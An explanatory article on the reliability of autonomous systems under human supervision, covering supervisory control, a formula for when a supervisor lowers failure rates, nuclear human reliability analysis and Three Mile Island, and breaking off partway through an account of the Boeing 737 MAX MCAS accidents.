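# Reliability of autonomous systems under human supervision, and the authority of the supervisor

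## What reliability means when a person supervises the machine

A supervised autonomous system is a machine that carries out a task by itself while one or more people watch it, approve its actions or correct them. Examples include an airliner on autopilot, a chemical plant that a computer runs while an operator sits in the control room, and a program that writes software and asks its user before it deletes a file. Reliability engineers estimate how often such systems fail, and human factors researchers study how people work with them.

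The supervisor is the person who monitors the machine while it works and can step in. Usually the supervisor is there because the machine sometimes makes mistakes. But supervisors make mistakes too, and may step in when the machine is working correctly, so adding one does not necessarily make the combined system more reliable. Whether it does depends on a few quantities that are easy to define but mostly hard to measure.

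### Reliability, failure rate and safety

Huang and Safie's *Addressing Uniqueness and Unison of Reliability and Safety for a Better Integration* gives the standard engineering definition of reliability as the probability that a system does what its designers intended, under stated conditions and for a stated time. For a machine that handles separate tasks, a number of tasks can replace the time.

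A machine's reliability depends on how much work it is expected to do without failing. Suppose a machine errs once in 1,000 tasks on average, and that its errors are independent. It then has about a 90 percent chance of completing 100 tasks without an error, but only about a 37 percent chance of completing 1,000. The failure rate can be stated without specifying an amount of work. It is the number of failures per hour of operation or, for machines that make one decision after another, per task.

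The stated conditions matter too, and somebody has to make sure they hold. Gorman and Payne (2019), in *Using Resilience to Inform Autonomous System Reliability Assessment*, point out that with an ordinary machine this is the user's job. The crewless ships they study may have no user at hand when the propeller fouls or the satellite positioning drops out. They distinguish a machine that follows a fixed procedure whatever happens (open-loop control) from one that senses disturbances and corrects for them (closed-loop control). An engineer can calculate the reliability of the first kind with a fault tree, a static diagram that combines the failure probabilities of the parts into one for the whole. A fault tree is poorly suited to the second kind, because it matters whether that machine can get back to an acceptable state after something has gone wrong, and how fast.

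A machine with a supervisor is a closed-loop system, even if the machine is simple, because the person does some of the sensing and correcting. This is the reason to treat the machine and its supervisors as one system and count their failures together. That system has not failed if the supervisor corrects an error in time, but it has failed if the supervisor ruins a good action.

Reliability also differs from safety, which Huang and Safie define as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, illness or damage. In their example, a reliable ice cream has the specified flavour, colour and nutrients every time, but that does not ensure it is safe to eat. The two properties overlap much more in rockets, yet a design choice can still improve one while reducing the other. A single-engine launcher has fewer parts to fail and is generally more likely to complete its mission, but a launcher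 with several engines is probably safer for the crew if it can keep flying after one shuts down. Supervision can produce the same conflict. A supervisor who halts the machine at every doubt may well prevent some accidents, but will also leave a lot of work undone.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, goes further in a column for Communications of the ACM, arguing that accidents can result from the way components interact even when every component works as specified. She distrusts attempts to calculate safety from failure probabilities. Of the hundreds of accident reports she has examined, almost all concerned systems whose risk assessments had shown that such an accident would not happen. Accident reports leave out the assessments that proved right, however, so they cannot show how often such assessments are wrong. Her other reasons for distrust do not depend on these reports. Most of these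 assessments cover only random hardware failures and assume that the failures are independent, and neither assumption suits a system that contains software and people.

### Supervisory control and the levels of automation

*Automation* (2003), a chapter in the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, defines automation as a device or system doing by itself something that a person used to do. The definition leaves open what the person does afterwards. In one common arrangement, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology engineer Thomas Sheridan named supervisory control, the computer runs its own loop of sensing, deciding and acting for short periods and within a restricted range of conditions. A person gives it instructions from time to time, keeps receiving information from it, and can take over.

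The idea of supervisory control developed partly through work on undersea machines. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed ways for people to control submersible vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, in places too deep or too dangerous for divers. In a supervisory control system being developed at MIT in those years, the operator could have the arm take a nut off a bolt by placing it on the nut, recording the position, and storing a short program to grip, turn half a circle, and pull. If the arm met strong resistance when it pulled, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm went back and turned it again. The operator watched and could take control by moving the control stick or stop everything with a button. Handover was a problem because the stick and the arm were usually in different positions at takeover, and the operator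 could not continue until they matched again.

Sheridan and Verplank's report also introduced the levels of automation, which people now usually quote as a ten-level scale. At the first level, the person does everything. At the second the computer lists the options, at the third it narrows them down, and at the fourth it proposes one. At the fifth it carries out its proposal if the person approves, and at the sixth it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At the seventh it acts first and always informs the person afterward. At the eighth it acts and informs the person only on request, and at the ninth only if it decides to. At the tenth it acts and ignores the person.

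The step from approval to veto looks small on this scale, but it reverses the meaning of silence. A supervisor who has stopped paying attention blocks the action at the fifth level and lets it through at the sixth. (A supervisor who approves everything without looking lets it through at both.)

Critics complained that the scale gives a designer no guidance on which level to choose. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank never intended it to do so and wanted to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or it isn't. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) addressed the question of choice in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They split the work into gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying the decision out, each of which can range from fully manual to fully automatic.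 For example, a hospital tool can be highly automatic in analysing scans while people choose the treatment and carry it out.

Automating one part of the work can affect reliability differently from automating another. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an experiment in which people worked on a changing control task at various levels of automation. Automating the carrying-out of actions improved performance during normal operation, but when the automation failed, the people it had relieved of that work recovered worse. This was a laboratory task, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a cockpit or a plant, but the experiment shows that the same design feature can improve normal performance and worsen recovery from failure.

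Looser terms are common today. In *Beyond Levels of Automation*, a person "in the loop" makes decisions in real time and controls the system directly, while a person "on the loop" sets goals and limits and keeps the authority to change what the machine does, without controlling each action. Most supervisors of capable machines are on the loop, where "authority" can mean several different things.

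### Who may set the goal, permit, stop and overrule

Authority is the recognised power to decide what the machine does. It includes the power to set the goal, to permit an action before it happens, to stop one that is under way, and to overrule the machine by replacing its decision with another. Stopping usually takes less knowledge than overruling, since the supervisor only has to see that something is wrong, not know what would be right. But stopping is less useful with an aircraft in flight, which cannot stand still as a factory robot can, so a supervisor who can only switch it off has very little power.

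Different parties can hold these powers. The operator works with the machine from hour to hour. The organisation that deploys it decides where it runs and how much time anyone has to check it. The developer built it and can retrain or redesign it, and a regulator can forbid its use or attach conditions. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe how this might look in a hospital where an AI tool searches head scans for bleeding. A radiologist corrects the tool's report on one patient. A senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a safety officer monitors the tool's accuracy for drift over weeks. Developers may retrain it, and a compliance officer can order them to. So the person who can overrule the tool on one scan may have no say in whether it makes the same error again.

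Feedback is separate from all of these powers. It consists of the ratings, corrections, interventions or demonstrations that a person or training procedure uses to adjust the machine's later behaviour. In the hospital example, the compliance officer acts on reports from patients, who supply feedback but can neither permit nor stop a diagnosis. A system can therefore end up following the judgement of people who have no authority over it, while the people who do have authority may never give it feedback.

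Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when necessary, and they judge its success by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. They add that an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise when to intervene and enough control to do so. An organisation can easily provide one without the other. They worry most about a person who is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to do it, which gives everyone else the illusion of control.

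Rules often require a human supervisor but leave the supervisor's powers vague. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require people to oversee high-risk AI systems, and Gaube and colleagues spend much of their paper trying to work out what those people would need. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) considers software that AI models build, defend and test, and accepts that other machines can do much of the checking. He reserves for people only authority over the specification (what the software ought to do), accountability for the result, and a last-resort power to halt. He treats authority over the specification and authority to halt as separate human roles, which seems sensible because the best person to say what a program should do may not be available when it has to be shut down.

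### When a supervisor lowers the failure rate

Suppose the machine makes an error on a share *p* of its tasks. The supervisor detects and corrects a share *r* of those errors in time (the catch rate). The supervisor also sometimes intervenes when the machine was right, which turns a share *w* of its correct actions into failures (the wrongful intervention rate).

A task can now fail in two ways. Either the machine errs and the supervisor misses it, which has probability *p*(1 − *r*), or the machine is right and the supervisor spoils the result, which has probability (1 − *p*)*w*. The two cannot happen on the same task, so the failure probability of the supervised system is their sum:

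*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*w*

Without a supervisor the failure probability would simply be *p*. The supervisor helps if the sum is smaller than *p*. Subtract the missed errors from both sides and this becomes (1 − *p*)*w* < *pr*: the supervisor has to repair more tasks than he or she ruins. Dividing through gives the condition in a form that is easier to use:

*r*/*w* > (1 − *p*)/*p*

The right-hand side is the number of correct actions the machine performs for each error, so it grows as the machine improves. The table uses invented numbers to show how quickly it grows. A machine with an error rate of 1 percent is replaced by one with an error rate of 0.1 percent. The supervisor now sees errors much less often, and the share he catches falls from nine in ten to half. With both machines, he spoils one correct action in 1,000.

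| Per 100,000 tasks | Earlier machine | Improved machine |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate *p* | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Catch rate *r* | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Wrongful intervention rate *w* | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Failures without a supervisor | 1,000 | 100 |
| Errors the supervisor misses | 100 | 50 |
| Correct actions the supervisor spoils | 99 | about 100 |
| Failures with a supervisor | 199 | about 150 |
| *r*/*w* | 900 | 500 |
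| Value that *r*/*w* must exceed | 99 | 999 |

Supervision cuts the earlier machine's failure rate from 1 percent to about 0.2 percent, but raises the improved machine's from 0.10 percent to about 0.15 percent.

In the example, this happens mainly because the supervisor intervenes wrongly, not because his attention slackens. For every error he could catch, there are now almost 1,000 correct actions he could spoil. If he still caught nine errors in ten, the improved machine would fail about 110 times in 100,000 under his supervision, compared with 100 times without it. If he caught every error, the supervised system would only match the unsupervised machine. As *p* approaches zero, the failure rate of the supervised system approaches *w*, the rate at which he spoils correct actions, so no improvement in the machine can bring it below *w*.

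Total failures fell from 199 to about 150, even though the catch rate dropped from 0.9 to 0.5, because the machine improved by more than the supervisor got worse. With these numbers, the catch rate could drop to zero and the system would only be back where it started, at about 200 failures. So evidence that people check a machine less carefully than they used to does not by itself show that the system has become less reliable, since that also depends on how *p* has changed.

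The formula counts every failure as equally bad, which is often wrong, since a missed error may kill someone and a needless stop may waste only a few minutes. Sheridan and Parasuraman had already allowed for such differences in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, which compares a person with an automatic device for detecting failures. Their criterion weighs the misses and false alarms of each by how bad they are and by how likely a failure is to begin with. The same correction works for a supervisor. If a missed error is ten times as bad as a wrongful intervention, the value that *r*/*w* must exceed drops to a tenth, from 999 to about 100 for the improved machine, and a supervisor with a ratio of 500 is well worth having. It can therefore be rational to keep a supervisor who makes the system fail more often, provided that the additional failures are minor.

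The formula is correct by construction, but it only combines three rates that must already be known, so it does not forecast anything. Those rates are hard to determine. The catch rate is especially hard because it depends on how often the machine errs, how long the supervisor has been watching, and which errors are left to catch.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the best-known account of why the catch rate might fall. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote it about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She observes that designers may regard the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, and therefore want to remove the operator from the system. But designers make errors too, and these can be a major source of operating trouble. Designers also automate the tasks they can work out how to automate, which leaves the operator with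 an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody has thought much about supporting.

The supervisor's remaining job is mainly to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong. Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with as few actions as possible, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. After years of monitoring, an expert may in practice be inexperienced again. If he takes over, he may make the process swing, and he will then find it hard to tell whether the fault is in the plant or in his own control of it. Yet he usually has to take over when something is already wrong, and he then needs to be more skilled than average.

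Knowledge also fades without use. People easily retrieve what they use often, and Bainbridge thinks that they develop a working understanding of a process only by applying what they know and seeing the results. She reports a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Operators also need short-lived knowledge of what the process is doing right now. On manual plants, they would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone monitoring an automated plant who has to take over in a hurry has no time to do this.

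Bainbridge does not think people can do the watching, though it looks like the easier part of the job. She cites laboratory vigilance studies going back to 1950 that found even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm must therefore do the watching, and then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a written log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

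Supervision weakens when the supervisor loses attention or skill. A supervisor whose attention has lapsed misses errors, which lowers *r*. Lost skill lowers *r* and also raises *w*, because the supervisor may notice an error but correct it badly, or mistake a healthy process for a faulty one and disturb it.

Bainbridge also argues that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task". The plant has an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, yet the operator is supposed to check that it does the job well. If the computer weighs more factors, faster and by more exact criteria than a person can, nobody can follow its decisions in real time, and the operator can only judge whether they look acceptable at a more general level. And if the computer is there because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear whose decision should prevail when the two disagree.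 Her conclusion is perhaps too strong as a general claim, because a person can often recognise a bad result without being able to produce a good one. But it holds where the result shows too late to act on, or where recognising it takes the same expertise as the task.

Her remedies are practical, though she acknowledges that most of them have limits. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or practise on a simulator, though no simulator can present a fault that nobody has thought of. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should shut itself down. A failure that develops within seconds needs an automatic response, and if engineers can't provide a reliable one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she would not build the plant. Automatic systems should also fail obviously, because a good controller compensates for a developing fault,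 which hides it until it is too large to control.

She rejects the suggestion of deliberately making the computer fail more often to keep the operator alert, because the operator would stop trusting it. Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the greatest investment in training operators.

Bainbridge's case is mostly argument, with some evidence. She did not measure how fast a catch rate falls, and she could not say whether it falls faster than machines improve, a comparison the formula would need. Experiments on drivers have since tested her claims about attention, and studies of doctors have tested her claims about skill.

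### What makes two checks independent

If a machine errs on one task in 100 and its supervisor misses one in ten of those errors, one task in 1,000 will go wrong unnoticed. If the one-in-ten figure comes from other errors, such as ones an examiner planted to test the supervisor, multiplying the two rates assumes that the machine's failures and the supervisor's are independent. This means that a failure by one on a given case makes a failure by the other on that case neither more nor less likely.

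Ghanem sets out the mathematics for software that one AI model writes and another checks, and it applies equally to a person who checks a machine. For each situation *x*, let *b*(*x*) be the probability that the first party makes an error, and *t*(*x*) the probability that the second misses it. Given the situation, suppose that chance alone decides each outcome. Averaged over all the situations that come up in use, the probability that an error gets past both is

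average of *b* × average of *t* + covariance of *b* and *t*

The covariance is positive if the situations that are hard for one party tend to be hard for the other. Eckhardt and Lee, whose model of software failure Ghanem builds on, saw that this can happen even when the two parties have never met, because some problems are hard for everybody. John Knight and Leveson confirmed this in an experiment with 27 programs written separately to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

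Separate desks, employers or suppliers therefore do not guarantee an independent check. Ghanem notes that the usual standard for independent checking of software covers technical, managerial and financial independence from the developer, and that two firms can meet all three criteria while relying on the same AI model. The value of the check depends on whether both parties make the same mistakes, which is less likely if they use different information or methods. Checkers are also better placed if they form a view before seeing the other party's answer, because the answer influences their judgement, but most supervisors of machines see the machine's answer first.

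Ghanem's test for dependence compares how often a checker misses the machine's own errors with how often it misses errors from elsewhere. If the two rates are equal, the checks appear independent. If the checker does worse on the machine's own errors, the checks share blind spots. A supervisor could also do better on the machine's own errors, which would be ideal. Ghanem notes that there is evidence of shared errors between pairs of AI models, but nobody has yet directly tested his larger claim about models that build, defend and test the same software.

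Dependence can also lower the catch rate without any change in the supervisor's attention or skill. Developers tend to remove the errors that people notice and report, so the errors that remain are disproportionately ones that people find hard to see.

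## How nuclear plants put a number on the operator

Since the 1970s, nuclear engineers have estimated the probability that an operator supervising a plant fails at a particular task. This work, called human reliability analysis, allows a plant's risk calculation to include the operator alongside the pumps and valves. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course that Kelly and Boring (2009) taught at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces the field back to studies of aircraft weapons systems at Sandia National Laboratories in the 1950s.

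Measuring operator reliability seemed worthwhile because people contribute much of the risk at nuclear plants. A 1985 study for the NRC put the human share at 50 to 70 percent. Control room operators account for only part of that. A 2002 study of 37 operating events found latent errors, which existed before anything visibly went wrong. Design deficiencies appeared 19 times among them and inadequate maintenance practices 17 times.

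### From a procedure to a probability

The best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Alan Swain and H. E. Guttmann set it out in 1983 in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) works through an example of the method.

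The reactor in the example has a small coolant leak, and the operators are following a written emergency procedure. They have to keep the pressure and temperature within a safe range, reduce the flow from the emergency injection pumps, cool the plant down, and later switch to recirculating the water when a storage tank runs low. The analyst visits the plant and has an operator talk through each step until the analyst could almost do it himself. He then lists the ways each step can go wrong. The operator may forget the step (an error of omission) or do it incorrectly (an error of commission). Bell and Swain list 27 possible errors for the people assigned to the control room.

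Coloured tape marks off the switches for the four injection valves, so an operator is unlikely to pick the wrong group. But a similar switch sits just to the right of the fourth, so Bell and Swain allow for an operator who uses three of the correct switches and that one.

Each error then gets a nominal probability from the handbook's tables. The probability of forgetting one step of a long written procedure is 0.01 if the procedure has no boxes to tick. Misreading a number has a probability of 0.001 on a digital display, 0.006 on a chart recorder and 0.01 on a graph. Picking the wrong switch from a row of similar-looking ones has a probability of 0.003, or 0.001 if the designers have grouped the switches by function. The nominal values therefore already partly reflect the quality of the interface.

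These values are for normal operation, so the analyst next adjusts them for the conditions, which the method calls performance shaping factors. Bell and Swain assume that the operators are experienced but under moderately high stress. For such operators, the handbook doubles the error probability on step-by-step tasks and multiplies it by five on dynamic tasks, where the operator has to keep watching several things and make decisions.

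| Possible error | Nominal probability | Under stress |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting to monitor pressure and temperature | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Misreading the pressure chart | 0.006 | 0.03 |
| Misreading the digital temperature display | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Misreading the pressure–temperature graph | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Forgetting to reduce the injection flow | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Adjusting the wrong injection valve | 0.003 | 0.006 |

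Finally, the analyst draws the possible errors as a tree with a fork at each one, and multiplies the probabilities along the branches. In this example any single error counts as a failure, so the operator must get all 27 forks right. An operator working alone would do so about 90 percent of the time with the nominal values, and about 71 percent of the time with the stress adjustments.

That figure, though it looks alarming, does not yet allow for anyone noticing and correcting the mistake. Analysts usually leave such recovery until last to save effort, because if an uncorrected error hardly affects the plant's safety, they do not need to work out how often somebody would correct it.

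The same procedure sends another operator out of the control room to set valves on lower levels of the plant. He works from spoken instructions and wears hot, uncomfortable protective clothing. Bell and Swain double his error probabilities for stress and double them again for the clothing, from 0.01 to 0.04 for each of three groups of valves. They add a 0.02 chance that nobody in the control room remembers to send him. Altogether, there is about a 13 percent chance that the job is not completed. Bell and Swain admit that some analysts might find the repeated doubling unreasonably cautious.

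A newer method, SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk–Human Reliability Analysis), needs much less detail. As Boring and Blackman describe it, the analyst starts from a predefined error rate, either for thinking or for acting, and multiplies it by up to eight factors, including available time, stress, training and the interface. The usual settings for a factor are nominal, degraded and severely degraded, and some factors also have a setting for better than nominal. The starting rate for an action is 0.001, so if one factor doubles it and another multiplies it by five, the result is 0.01. Under NRC guidance, the analyst then corrects for dependence on earlier failures and finally applies a minimum value, because multiplying several small probabilities can easily produce an implausibly low one.

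### Where the number enters the plant's risk model

A plant's probabilistic risk assessment starts with a problem, such as a leak, and traces the sequences of successes and failures that could follow. Fault trees give the probability that each safety system fails. Human errors are also events in these trees. According to Bell and Swain, the analyst can enter a human error for a single component, a whole system or the entire response to the accident.

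Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain leak happens once in 1,000 years of operation and damages the core unless the operators switch to recirculation in time. If they fail once in 100 attempts, this sequence damages a core once in 100,000 years. Making the operators ten times more reliable would reduce the risk as much as making leaks ten times rarer. A plant can therefore use the operators' failure rate to compare better training or a clearer panel with a better pipe.

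Analysts also run the model on past events to see how close they came to disaster. Kelly and Boring cite a 1996 event at the Wolf Creek plant, for which the model gave a core damage probability of 0.0052. Human error accounted for all of the increase over the normal risk. For a 1993 event at Haddam Neck, it accounted for 48 percent of the increase.

### What a second person adds

A second operator could check the first, which seems worthwhile when the chance of error is 29 percent, but THERP usually treats the two as dependent. It has five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the probability that the second check fails if the first has failed. In the table, *P* is the probability that the second would fail on its own. The last column is for a first check that also fails with probability 0.01.

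| Dependence | Second check fails, given that the first failed | With *P* = 0.01 | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *P* | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19*P*)/20 | 0.0595 | about 0.0006 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*P*)/7 | about 0.151 | about 0.0015 |
| High | (1 + *P*)/2 | 0.505 | about 0.005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that all five formulas have the same form. The second check fails with probability *d* + (1 − *d*)*P*, where *d* is the degree of dependence. This can be read as the second person following the first into the error in a share *d* of cases and checking independently in the rest. Low, moderate and high dependence set *d* at one twentieth, one seventh and one half.

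So with high dependence, two people are only about twice as safe as one, not 100 times. Making the second person better hardly helps. If *P* falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the second check fails with probability 0.5005 instead of 0.505. To gain more, the plant has to reduce *d*, for instance by having the second person read a different instrument.

The level of dependence matters a great deal in the coolant-leak example. The handbook assumes high dependence between two control-room operators, and low to moderate dependence between them and the shift supervisor. Bell and Swain use high dependence for the pair who stay in the control room. Suppose a second operator of equal ability checked the first on all 27 possible errors. If their errors were independent, the chance of an uncorrected error would fall from 29 percent to about 1 percent, but with high dependence it would fall only to about 16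 percent.

Bell and Swain say there are no fixed rules for choosing the level, so the analyst has to study the situation and judge. Their formulas cover only cases where one failure makes another more likely. If the first operator's mistake puts the second on guard, the analyst needs another basis for the estimate. The formulas also don't cover wrongful interventions by the second operator.

Yang and Park found no documented basis for the values of one twentieth, one seventh and one half. Swain and Guttmann recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years. Yang and Park tried to estimate *d* from an experiment in which student operators raised the power of a simulated reactor from 2 to 50 percent. For eight pairs of actions, they measured how often participants who failed the earlier action also failed the later one, and compared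 this with a baseline error rate of 0.001. Their estimates of *d* ranged from about 20 percent to 100 percent, all above THERP's moderate level.

These estimates are very rough. Each of the eight pairs had only 12 to 16 trials and one or two joint failures, and having at least one joint failure in every pair pushes the estimates up. Yang and Park also measured successive actions by the same person rather than actions by two different operators. Still, they found in a preliminary result that dependence was lower when the two actions used different parts of the display, which fits the earlier argument about independent checks.

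### Who acts first, and what happened at Three Mile Island

Plant designers divide authority between machine and operator partly by time. After a serious fault, automatic systems shut the reactor down and start the emergency cooling. The safety analysis must show that the plant would remain safe for an initial period even if the operators did nothing. The length of that period depends on the country and the design.

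Diagnosis takes time, and THERP has a separate model for it. The model gives the probability that the control-room crew has failed to recognise and diagnose an abnormal event, as a function of the time since its first compelling sign. The coolant-leak example is set about an hour into the accident, when three reactor operators and a technical adviser are available. The storage tank should not run low until at least an hour and a half after the leak starts, so they have time to prepare for the switch to recirculation.

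But operators can still do harm under a rule that gives them no credit for helping. On 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the cooling system and then stuck open, so coolant kept escaping. A lamp on the panel went out when the valve received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed.

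The emergency injection pumps started automatically, as designed, and began to replace the lost water. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, the tank that controls the system's pressure. They had been trained never to let it fill completely, and they concluded that the system had too much water, so they cut back the injection. In fact the reactor was losing water, and about half of its core melted. A presidential commission concluded that the accident would have stayed minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling running.

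The operators had the authority to overrule a working safety system, and they used it because they had misread the state of the plant. They weren't careless about safety, and several people in the room had misread it in the same way. More people looking at the same misleading instruments would not necessarily have helped. The dependence formulas describe this situation.

The procedure in Bell and Swain's example leaves operators with the authority to override the automatic system. It still requires them to override the injection valves and reduce the flow, as the crew at Three Mile Island did. But they must first check the pressure and temperature against a curve that shows whether the coolant is safely below boiling, because if it isn't, reducing the flow would be a mistake. The procedure also includes a caution added because of Three Mile Island.

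The accident also exposes a weakness in human reliability analysis. Bell and Swain write that analysts mostly ask whether operators follow a given instruction correctly, and only occasionally consider actions that the procedure doesn't call for. The handbook's tables mostly concern people following rules, and Bell and Swain acknowledge that relatively little information exists on errors of interpretation and decision. An analyst can therefore estimate fairly easily how often someone forgets to open a valve, but will find it much harder to estimate how often a crew will misunderstand the plant and confidently close one that should stay open. Bell and Swain analyze the actions behind the Three Mile Island caution separately because those actions have special implications.

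Later methods account more fully for the thinking that comes before an action. IDHEAS-ECA, an NRC method, divides a human task into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams, any of which can fail. The NRC has also developed a new dependence model, in which the analyst asks how the failure of one action changes the context of the next. This model seems closer to what happened at Three Mile Island, where the crew's mistaken belief that the relief valve had closed affected how they interpreted the water level.

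### Practice as a condition of authority

An operator who rarely has to intervene will lose practice, as Bainbridge warned, and US rules try to prevent this by tying the right to operate a reactor to recent work. The NRC's regulation 10 CFR 55.53, as summarised in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026), requires a licensed operator to do the job for at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts (56 or 60 hours) each calendar quarter. An operator who falls short has to complete 40 hours of supervised shift work before resuming the job independently.

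A licence alone therefore does not give an operator authority over the reactor. A fully qualified operator who has been away from the controls may still have to work under someone else for a week.

The shift requirement is easy to check, but hours in a control room are only loosely related to skill in an emergency. On most shifts nothing goes wrong, so an operator could meet the requirement every quarter without handling a serious leak. The requirement probably does more to keep operators familiar with the plant and its current condition, which Bainbridge also considered necessary.

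Other rules cover rare events. Every licensed operator takes an annual operating test, and the requalification programme includes yearly practice of specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary. This is close to the remedy Bainbridge proposed, which she noted cannot cover unforeseen faults. Gan and Gan, who model expertise as a reserve that wears away without practice, add that such rules count practice and test proficiency at fixed intervals, whereas operators need to be able to detect a given error without the usual aids until help arrives.

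### How far to trust the numbers

Bell and Swain acknowledge that they had little data. Most of the handbook's probabilities come from tasks outside nuclear plants that seemed to require similar behaviour. They write that the models lack validation "in the strictest sense", and present the method largely as an attempt to standardise how analysts work.

The handbook attaches an uncertainty range to each probability. With a typical error factor of 3, the analyst divides and multiplies the central value by 3, so a probability of 0.01 has a range from about 0.003 to 0.03. The range is meant to contain 90 percent of the values that would occur across different situations, but it too rests on judgement, so it isn't a statistical confidence interval.

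In 1983 Bell and Swain expected that simulator exercises would soon reduce this uncertainty. Such data have accumulated, and the NRC's newer method draws on operational records, simulator studies and published experiments, though it still uses expert judgement as well. The reliability of competent operators is hard to measure because they seldom make the errors in question. Yang and Park used students because professional operators hardly ever made mistakes on their simplified simulator. If an error has a probability of 0.001, a researcher would need about 10,000 attempts to observe it ten times, and few control rooms can spare the crews for that.

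Defenders of the method can reply that a plant mainly needs the ranking of errors. If the handbook's probabilities are all too high by a factor of three, the total risk will be wrong, but the most dangerous error will still be at the top of the list, and the plant can still spend its money on preventing it. This defence is reasonable as long as the probabilities are all wrong by roughly the same factor.

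Dependence can change that proportion. For example, one error might have a probability of 0.02 and be checked by a second operator, while another has a probability of 0.002 and is not checked. If the second operator is independent and also has a 0.02 probability of missing the error, the checked error gets through with a probability of 0.0004, which makes the unchecked error five times as likely. With high dependence, the checked error gets through with a probability of about 0.01, which makes it five times as likely as the unchecked one. The analyst chooses the level of dependence by judgement, and that choice can reverse the ranking. Bell and Swain recommend changing one assumption at a time to see how much the result changes, and the level of dependence is an obvious one to try.

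## The pilot's reaction in the Boeing 737 MAX safety analysis

Aircraft manufacturers normally estimate how often the equipment will fail and assume that the crew will respond correctly when it does, whereas nuclear analysts assign the operator a failure probability. Boeing made this assumption about the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a flight-control function on its 737 MAX airliner. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings activated MCAS on two of these aircraft. Neither crew responded as Boeing had assumed, and 346 people died.

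### What MCAS did

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than the previous 737 and redesigned their housings. Early in the design, it found that these changes tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian transport safety committee's account of the first crash, Boeing added MCAS to meet US rules, which don't allow the pitch controls to get lighter as the aircraft approaches a stall, and to make the MAX handle so much like its predecessor that pilots could switch to it without simulator training.

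MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It activated only when the autopilot was off, the flaps were retracted and the angle of attack was above a threshold, and it moved the stabiliser back once the angle had fallen. Pilots also move the stabiliser, using switches on the control wheel. This is called trimming, and it saves them from constantly pushing or pulling on the control column. The column moves the elevator, a hinged surface on the stabiliser. If the stabiliser is too far out of position, pulling on the column may not be enough to hold the nose up.

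The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. The two flight-control computers alternated from flight to flight, and each read the sensor on its own side. If that sensor read far too high, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight. The pilot could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS activated again five seconds after the pilot released them. To stop MCAS from activating again, the crew had to use two cutout switches, which disconnect the electric trim motor and leave the pilots to trim by turning a wheel by hand.

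### Three flights with a false reading

On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX because speed and altitude readings had repeatedly disappeared from the captain's display. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair firm had calibrated it wrongly. A test after installation should have revealed the error, but the engineer didn't record the readings, and KNKT, Indonesia's transport accident investigator, could not establish whether the test was done properly.

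The aircraft flew to Jakarta that evening. The stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, was active on the captain's side from lift-off. The captain handed control to the first officer, compared the instruments and concluded that his own were wrong. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. The first officer said that the aircraft was too heavy to hold back, and an off-duty pilot in the observer's seat warned that it was diving. The captain turned off the electric trim with the cutout switches, turned it back on, and turned it off again when the problem returned. The crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and 12 activations of MCAS, to reach this solution.

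The crew continued to Jakarta, trimming by hand, with the stick shaker still going. In the aircraft's log the captain reported the disagreeing speed and altitude readings and a warning light, but did not mention the stick shaker or the cutout switches. The engineer in Jakarta flushed some air-data lines, cleaned a connector and released the aircraft.

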